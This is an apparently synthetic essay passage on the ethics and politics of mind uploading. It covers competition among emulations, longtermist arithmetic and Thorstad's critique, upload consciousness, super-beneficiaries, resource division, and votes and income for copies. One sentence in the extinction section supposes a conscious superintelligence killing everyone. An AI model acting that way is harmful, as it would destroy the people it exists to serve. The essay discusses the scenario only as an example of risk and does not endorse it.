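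Bostrom presented these outcomes as possibilities, not predictions. He thought preventing them would probably require a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level, such as a world government, that could tax or restrict the ruthless competitors. Two years earlier he had warned that such an evolutionary process, or a race to colonise space, might be impossible to stop once under way.

Armstrong and Sandberg give a reason to think that space colonisation need not drive this process. Hanson had argued that settlers would evolve towards using up everything to expand faster. In his model, colonists hop from star to star, so selection acts on many generations of colonies. But if a civilisation fires probes directly at all its targets, there may be only two steps between the first culture and its furthest colony. This is a good reply to Hanson, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's argument,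 because uploads around a single star could go through thousands of generations of copying while the probes were still in flight.

Another possible reply is that competition might not be able to remove consciousness. When a reader proposed keeping an em's intellect and cutting out its self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that one could cut out to do this and leave the rest working. Saad argues more broadly that evolution was selecting for capable agents and produced beings that matter morally, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if few other ways of producing capable agents did the same. If he is right, economic competition will probably produce conscious minds as well. But Bostrom's modules would be new programs, each with a narrow task, rather than brains with a part removed. Evolution also never had the option of outsourcing a task such as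 arithmetic to a separate program.

If the modules did win, a few billion biological humans could be the majority of conscious beings in a galaxy full of busy machines.

### What could stop it

Extinction is the most obvious obstacle. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, counting both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some of these disasters could still leave a digital majority. If a conscious artificial superintelligence killed everyone, all the minds left on Earth would be digital, but none would be uploads.

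Progress could also stop short of uploading. Bostrom considered that the technology might prove too difficult, or that a repressive world government might permanently freeze research. Biological people would also remain the majority if his transcending upload, which makes itself vastly more intelligent than everyone else, took charge, stopped anyone else from uploading and didn't copy itself.

Uploads could become the majority without leaving the solar system, so a failure to expand would limit their numbers but not necessarily their share of the population. Some indirect evidence suggests that expansion is rare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached ours by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, but we see no sign of any. Intelligent life may be extremely uncommon, which would not stop us from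 expanding, or something may stop civilisations before they spread. Armstrong and Sandberg think their result makes the second explanation less likely, because whatever stopped the others would have to stop almost every civilisation in millions of galaxies.

Governments could limit copying, but a law that slowed it would only postpone an upload majority. If the number of uploads could double no more than once every 50 years, 1,000 of them would still pass eight billion in about 1,150 years. A cap on the total would prevent one, but it would have to cover every computer, since a thousand uploads who escaped with a factory could copy themselves into a majority in a few decades. The cap would be easiest to impose before anyone left the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes could then enforce it around other stars.

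Finally, people might prefer biological life. If coarse emulations are good enough, that preference would have to be almost universal to prevent an upload majority, because uploads could outnumber biological humans using about 0.03% of a galaxy's energy. If an upload has to include the electrical detail of every neuron, biological humans could stay in the majority with little more than a quarter of the energy.

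## What a mostly digital civilisation would mean morally and politically

Whether anyone should welcome an upload majority depends partly on how much moral weight to give people who don't exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom gave them the same weight as people alive today. On that view, nearly all potential value lies in the future, most of it around other stars.

### What one percentage point is worth

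Bostrom estimated that computers in the Virgo Supercluster could run 10^38 human lives a century, so each second of delay in settling it loses about 10^29 potential lives. If only biological humans could live there, the loss would still be more than ten trillion a second. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay would lose only a small part of the future that extinction would lose entirely.

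Suppose that the stars stay usable for T years, and that every year of a settled universe is worth the same. A delay of d years loses at most d/T of the total value, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 1/100 of it. The delay is therefore worth accepting if

d < T / 100

If T is a billion years, the longest acceptable delay is ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the limit at over ten million years.

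The size of the population cancels out of this comparison, so the answer is the same for uploads and biological humans. Uploads do make a difference when the interests of future people are weighed against those of present people. Suppose a project raised the chance of filling one galaxy by one in a trillion. If the galaxy would hold 10^21 biological humans, the project would be worth 10^9 lives, about an eighth of the people now alive. If it would hold 10^36 uploads, the project would be worth 10^24 lives, which would outweigh any present need.

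The argument assumes that welfare adds up across lives, so a happy life counts just as much however many others there are. Someone who values variety might disagree, particularly if most uploads were copies of a few hundred workers. Bostrom replied that the conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what matters adds up in this way.

Bostrom's argument also relies on not discounting the future. He thought it could accommodate some discounting, but at a constant rate of even 1% a year, each year of delay would lose about 1% of the total value. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about one year instead of ten million.

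Finally, the future lives have to be worth living. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. But an employer with a million copies of a cheap worker might have no reason to provide them, even if it could.

### People who already exist

On a person-affecting view, what matters is how our actions affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each existing life. That would be a terrible loss, though roughly comparable in scale to the losses from poverty and disease. The speed of technological progress would matter more on this view, since people alive today can enjoy advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

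Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this view to the decision whether to build a superintelligent AI. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that with it they could stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

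This holds for any risk below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Anyone who counts future people as much as present people will find a 97% limit appalling. In an online discussion of the paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

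The paper leaves out the interests of digital minds. What a person-affecting view implies about uploads depends heavily on personal identity. If Ruth survives as her upload, running it faster gives an existing person more subjective years of life, and Shulman and Bostrom note that gains of this kind count even on person-affecting views. If the upload is a new person, those years are not a reason to create it on such a view.

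Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting view would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers replies that "creating happy people is neutral" and "an action is good only if it makes somebody better off" are different claims. Someone could reject the second because of climate change and still accept the first. He is right, and the first claim is enough to remove any duty to fill a galaxy with happy uploads.

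Some people think that creating happy lives is neutral but creating miserable ones is wrong. On this asymmetric view, adding a galaxy of uploads would be at best neutral, and could be a moral disaster if many of them were miserable.

### Thorstad's corrections

Philosophers who count future people equally can still dispute the usual calculations of how much is at stake in existential risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives are better, but argues that these calculations are inflated.

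One of the claims he disputes is Bostrom's later one that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives even if humanity never left the Earth. That assumes the Earth could support 10^16 more lives over a billion years. But to have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, and many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. From that level, the risk would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay there to achieve a reduction that sounds tiny. People alive now can do much less about the risk in a million years than about the risk this century.

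Thorstad also objects to ignoring background risk, meaning all the dangers that a given precaution doesn't affect. If N people live in each century, and every century brings a risk r of extinction, the expected number of future lives is about

N × (1 − r) / r

At r = 20%, this is only four times N, no matter how long the stars last. That reduces one estimate of future lives in the Milky Way from 10^36 to 4 × 10^25.

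Even the lower figure is based on a galaxy that is full from the start. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years to cross it. If a civilisation has a 1% risk of not surviving each century, its chance of lasting that long is about 2 × 10^−44. Multiplying this by 10^36 uploads gives an expected population of far less than one person a million years from now.

Even an extinction risk of 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, is enough to make filling the galaxy almost impossible. A standard figure is 0.1% a year, but *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites a suggestion that this is at least ten times too high.

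The case is stronger if the risk might fall close to zero and stay there, for example once people had settled many stars. The same reply quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to say that humanity is either very likely or very unlikely to survive a billion years. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. But someone who gave that one chance in a thousand would still expect 10^33 uploads in the galaxy. The case then depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous number, which is the weakness of many such arguments. Spreading out might also protect uploads less than it would protect biological humans. Bostrom and Shulman warn of cyberattacks that exploit flaws shared by many digital minds, and a radio signal could carry such an attack from star to star.

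However, uploads could be numerous without filling a whole galaxy. If Armstrong and Sandberg's machines could surround the Sun with solar collectors in a few decades, 10^25 uploads might be running long before the cumulative risk of extinction grew large. Even with a 20% risk of extinction each century, the expected number of century-long lives would be 4 × 10^25. Thorstad's correction reduces the expected number of lives much less in this scenario than in a slow biological expansion.

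Thorstad's remaining objection is that people confuse the number of lives a place could support with the number it is likely to have. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, according to one projection he cites. He accepts that digital minds programmed to value expansion might be much more likely to fill the available room. He adds that anyone who wants huge populations may therefore have reason to favour digital minds even at the expense of humans, and leaves readers to judge that implication. Ordinary uploads would start with ordinary human attitudes to having children, but a few who were keen to copy themselves would be enough to fill the room.

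### If nobody is there to enjoy it

All these figures count uploads, but on most views an upload without consciousness has no welfare. If Tononi and Koch are right that ordinary computers would have almost no consciousness even when simulating a brain, a galaxy with 10^36 uploads could hold almost no happiness, even though the uploads would describe their lives as wonderful.

Multiplying by the probability of consciousness doesn't deal very well with the risk that uploads aren't conscious. If uploads would outnumber biological humans by R to one on the same energy, expected welfare is higher with uploads whenever the chance that they are conscious exceeds 1/R. At Bostrom's original ratio, one chance in 10^15 would be enough. At 3,600 to one, the earlier estimate for a model of spiking neurons on ideal hardware, it would take about 0.03%. Under this rule, someone who thought it 99% likely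 that uploads felt nothing would still have to favour filling the galaxy with them, while expecting it to contain no experience. But if each upload needed more power than a biological human, biological humans would be the better choice even if uploads were certainly conscious.

Reserving some energy for biological humans would limit the loss if uploads are not conscious. If a galaxy could support 10^21 biological humans, giving them 1% of its energy would support at least 10^19 conscious people whichever theory is true, and would reduce the number of uploads by only 1%.

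Some theories of well-being imply that such a galaxy would have value even if nobody there felt anything. Unconscious uploads could live well on the theory that a good life consists in having one's desires satisfied. Other theories list several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account on which the best achievements meet a challenging goal through plans that divide into increasingly intricate sub-plans. Unconscious uploads could have such achievements, for example by building a cathedral the size of a planet.

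The desire theory implies that an engineer could design a mind whose only wish was that there be at least fourteen stars, and that its life would go perfectly while using almost no resources. Shulman and Bostrom describe this strange consequence without endorsing it. If such a life seems worthless, something besides satisfaction must matter. That might be consciousness, or it might be that desires have to be reasonable, as Ruth's wish to finish her novel is. The achievement view avoids this consequence, though a sceptic can still ask who the cathedral would be good for.

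### Cheap suffering

If uploads are conscious, the same ease of copying could produce more misery than has ever existed. If one miserable life is as bad as ten happy lives are good, a population is better than nothing only if fewer than one in eleven of its members is miserable. If one miserable life is as bad as a hundred happy lives are good, the limit is about one in a hundred. Preventing extinction would do little good if the future population were near the limit, and would do harm if it were beyond it. In either case, improving people's lives would matter more than ensuring that they exist.

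Uploads may be capable of more intense pain than pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. A faithful upload would inherit this imbalance, though engineers might correct it in a mind designed from scratch.

Bostrom and Shulman think that nobody should put a digital mind capable of informed consent to work without that consent, but they doubt that consent is enough protection. An employer might find one person in a million who would agree to almost anything, then copy that person until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass, all of whom had consented. Bostrom and Shulman therefore also want to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having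 been created.

Deletion could become routine too. If owners replaced obsolete uploads every week, about 1.2 million computers would be enough to end some 62 million lives a year, roughly the number of people who now die worldwide. Each deleted upload would be a week old but psychologically an adult, and capable of living for centuries. Shulman and Bostrom think this might give it an especially strong claim to more time, if dying young is a great deprivation. The claim is weaker if the replacement is a copy from the same scan and the two count as one person, because the loss is then closer to a week of amnesia.

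Stealing an uploaded mind's file could amount to kidnapping, and the thief could run the victim for years on a private machine where no one would see it. Hackers could also commit mass murder by erasing a population, then run their own workers on the same hardware and take over the economy intact. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would have to monitor every computer, including private ones, that could hold such minds. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report any crime and then delete its memories of everything else. That would protect privacy better than a human inspector could, provided the government didn't secretly keep a copy.

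### Super-beneficiaries

Even if uploads avoided misery, there would still be the question of what they could claim from everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone to a "utility monster" that gained more from each sacrifice than its victims lost. A *super-patient*, by contrast, has higher moral status than a human, so its interests would count for more than a human's equal interests.

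Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could get more welfare from resources than humans do. They don't say which apply to ordinary uploads, so the last column here is inferred from what an upload is.

| Path | What it means | Does a faithful upload of Ruth qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Fast, cheap copying | Yes, as a group |
| Cost of living | Less energy or money per year of life | Only if a fairly coarse emulation is enough |
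| Subjective speed | More lived time per calendar year | Yes, if someone pays for more hardware |
| Hedonic skew | More time in pleasant states | Partly; no illness or ageing, but she still gets bored |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures beyond human limits | No |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wants that are trivially easy to satisfy | No, though virtual houses are cheap |
| Preference strength | Wants stronger than any human's | No |
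| Objective goods | Superhuman knowledge, virtue or achievement | Partly, with a longer life to pursue them |
| Mind scale | A more efficient size or structure than a human brain | No |

An engineer could edit Ruth's upload to give it most of what it lacks. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a biological human's mind could destroy personal identity, and the same danger applies to an upload. After enough changes, the upload would be a designed mind that had once been Ruth.

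Mathers objects to the first path. A super-beneficiary is an individual, and having many uploads doesn't make any of them better at turning resources into well-being, or make them more efficient as a group. If 1,000 uploads each got as much well-being from a dollar as a biological human does, giving the money to them rather than to humans would produce no extra welfare.

This is a fair criticism of the definition. But a group can also have a larger claim simply because it has more members. A thousand equally needy people can ask for a thousand shares, and in a democracy they have a thousand votes. Mathers also notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would need fewer resources. That is a serious gap for uploads, because the earlier estimates of the power needed to run one range from 3 watts to 28 megawatts, compared with 10 kilowatts for a biological human.

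Pleasures are also hard to compare between different minds, and Mathers doubts that one mind's best experience can be more intense than another's. A commenter on his post suggests that uploads could help. Researchers could start with an exact digital copy of someone's brain, whose experiences should match the original's, and change it in small steps designed to intensify them. If every step was clearly an increase, the final mind would have more intense experiences than the original, though researchers might still be unable to say how much more intense.

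### Agar's case for not creating them

Shulman and Bostrom report that the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes creating "posthumans" with some combination of higher moral status, more power and more potential for well-being. He argues that once such beings existed, we might have to transfer some, perhaps all, of our resources to them. This gives humans a reason not to create them, even if their lives would be splendid.

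The argument is strongest before any uploads exist. People have no obligation to beings that will never exist, but they can't refuse to feed someone who already exists just because creating that person was a mistake. So if Agar is right, people should decide before creating the first uploads.

Agar's argument applies better to designed super-beneficiaries than to uploads. Ruth's upload would have Ruth's needs and, if conscious, her moral status, so one such upload would threaten nobody. The danger would come from unlimited copying, which governments could limit without banning uploads. If uploading is survival, as Bostrom and Shulman think it can be, a ban would also leave existing people to die so that others could keep a larger share.

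A society could instead create uploads and openly favour biological humans, as states now favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. A milder form of favouritism would put members of one's own community first, but uploads could belong to that community too, since they would have families, jobs and neighbours. Ruth's husband, for example, is closer to her upload than to a stranger on another continent.

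### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom would rather find a division that suits both sides. They compare three policies:

| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | Nothing |
| B | Nothing | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

For a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, B is best and C is about 99.99% as good. For ordinary humans, A is best, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest C may be more than 90% as good because an economy with digital workers would be so rich. They favour C because both sides can accept it and it limits the loss if either side's moral theory is wrong.

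A strict utilitarian might object to C because 0.01% of a galaxy has room for 10^32 uploads. But C is still the better choice if holding out for B would add even a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up with A.

The 90% figure is less well supported. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom never derive it, and supposes they mean that extra wealth helps people less and less as they get richer. If eight billion people shared the Sun's whole output, as under policy A, each would have about 5 × 10^16 watts. Under C, they would share 0.01% of it, and each would have 5 × 10^12 watts, a quarter of all the energy that humanity now uses. If every tenfold increase above 10 kilowatts added one unit of welfare, A would give each person 12.7 units and C would give 8.7, so C would be about 69% as good for humans. To reach 90%, welfare would have to level off faster than that, or digital workers would have to make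 the total supply of resources much larger. If they made it 10,000 times larger, the humans' 0.01% would equal everything they could have had without digital workers.

Shares could be larger. Bostrom and Shulman think the case for giving every person at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe is plausible. Bostrom counts 10^20 reachable stars, so a quadrillionth would be 100,000 stars, and eight billion such shares would total 0.0008% of the accessible universe. They think the case for reserving about 10% for humanity is weaker but still plausible.

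The policies don't specify which group an upload of a living person belongs to. If Ruth's upload counts as human, it shares in the 0.01%, and perhaps its copies do too. Each person's part of the human share could then shrink to almost nothing, even if super-beneficiaries took none of it. To prevent this, the human share would have to be divided among the people alive when the division began, so that anyone who made copies had to provide for them out of a single share.

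### Votes for copies

Suppose a town rejects a new airport by 5,100 votes to 4,900. One supporter then makes 201 copies of herself, asks for a fresh ballot, and wins by a single vote without breaking the rule of one person, one vote.

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing rules about copying by asking whether we would accept the same rules if biological humans could duplicate themselves. They expect that we would change our constitutions before we let elections depend on who could afford the most clones. People who copy themselves could be required to share their voting power with their copies, in which case the airport supporter and her copies would have 1/202 of a vote each.

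Sharing one vote among the copies is fair on the day of the ballot, but it looks less fair after fifty years, when they have separate careers and different political views. A biological child gets a full vote on reaching adulthood, no matter how many siblings it has. Giving each copy a full vote after 18 years would treat copies and children alike, but if the copies doubled every year, one person could have 262,144 of them by then. So the test supports sharing votes mainly while copying is fast. Uploads who copied themselves about as slowly as humans have children would have a good claim to full votes for their copies.

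Sharing also needs an exception for theft. Otherwise, Ruth's enemies could take away her vote by stealing her scan and running a million copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies that someone mass-produces illegally, to remove the incentive. This would protect Ruth, but the copies would lose political rights because of a crime committed against them.

### Income and reproduction

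A basic income has the same problem. Suppose a country pays $20,000 a year to each of ten million people who have lost their jobs to machines, at a total cost of $200 billion a year. Then 90 million unemployed uploads join the population, each of which costs $1,000 a year to run. If everyone gets an equal share of the same budget, each receives $2,000, which is enough for the uploads to live comfortably but too little to keep the biological humans from starving. If the government instead tries to fund as many years of life as it can, the humans do even worse, because $20,000 keeps either one human or 20 uploads alive for a year.

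Mathers replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they need more, and hardly anyone calls that discrimination against everybody else. On the same principle, the government could pay each human $20,000 and each upload $1,000.

This seems fair, but the bill rises to $290 billion. If the number of uploads doubles every year, payments to them alone will cost $720 billion three years later. No level of payment would stay affordable if the doubling continued, so a guaranteed income for everyone would require limits on reproduction much sooner than it would for biological humans.

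A society of uploads might need to limit reproduction, even though that sounds like a grave violation of liberty. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Some would have huge numbers of children they couldn't support, and society would surely intervene. It might issue permits by quota, or require a bond large enough to meet each child's needs. If an upload cost $1,000 a year to support, a bond earning 2% above inflation would need to be $50,000.

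A bond protects both the copy and the taxpayer, but it would also restrict reproduction to those who can afford it, a rule most countries would not tolerate for human parents. A quota avoids that problem but lets officials decide who may have descendants. The comparison with the reactor justifies some limit on rapid copying, but both kinds of limit remain troubling.

### Keeping the bargain

Any division of votes and money would have to last while digital minds grew more numerous and powerful. Bostrom and Shulman point out that upheavals might come much faster in a digital society. If uploads ran at 1,000 times human speed and went through one revolution per subjective century, a biological human who lived to 80 would have to keep her property through 800 of them.

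Shulman and Bostrom's main suggestion is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that *want* to protect the human minority. They admit that this may be objectionable, since many people would be disturbed if parents engineered a child's loyalties before birth. But they give two reasons it might be more acceptable with digital minds. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. And a mind designed as a whole might hold its loyalty without the guilt or inner conflict that an engineered child could feel.

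Neither reason applies to uploads. Ruth's upload would have Ruth's values by default, and a loyalty added afterwards could conflict with opinions she had formed over forty years. A civilisation of uploads would have to persuade its citizens to keep the bargain, or scan only people who already believed in it.
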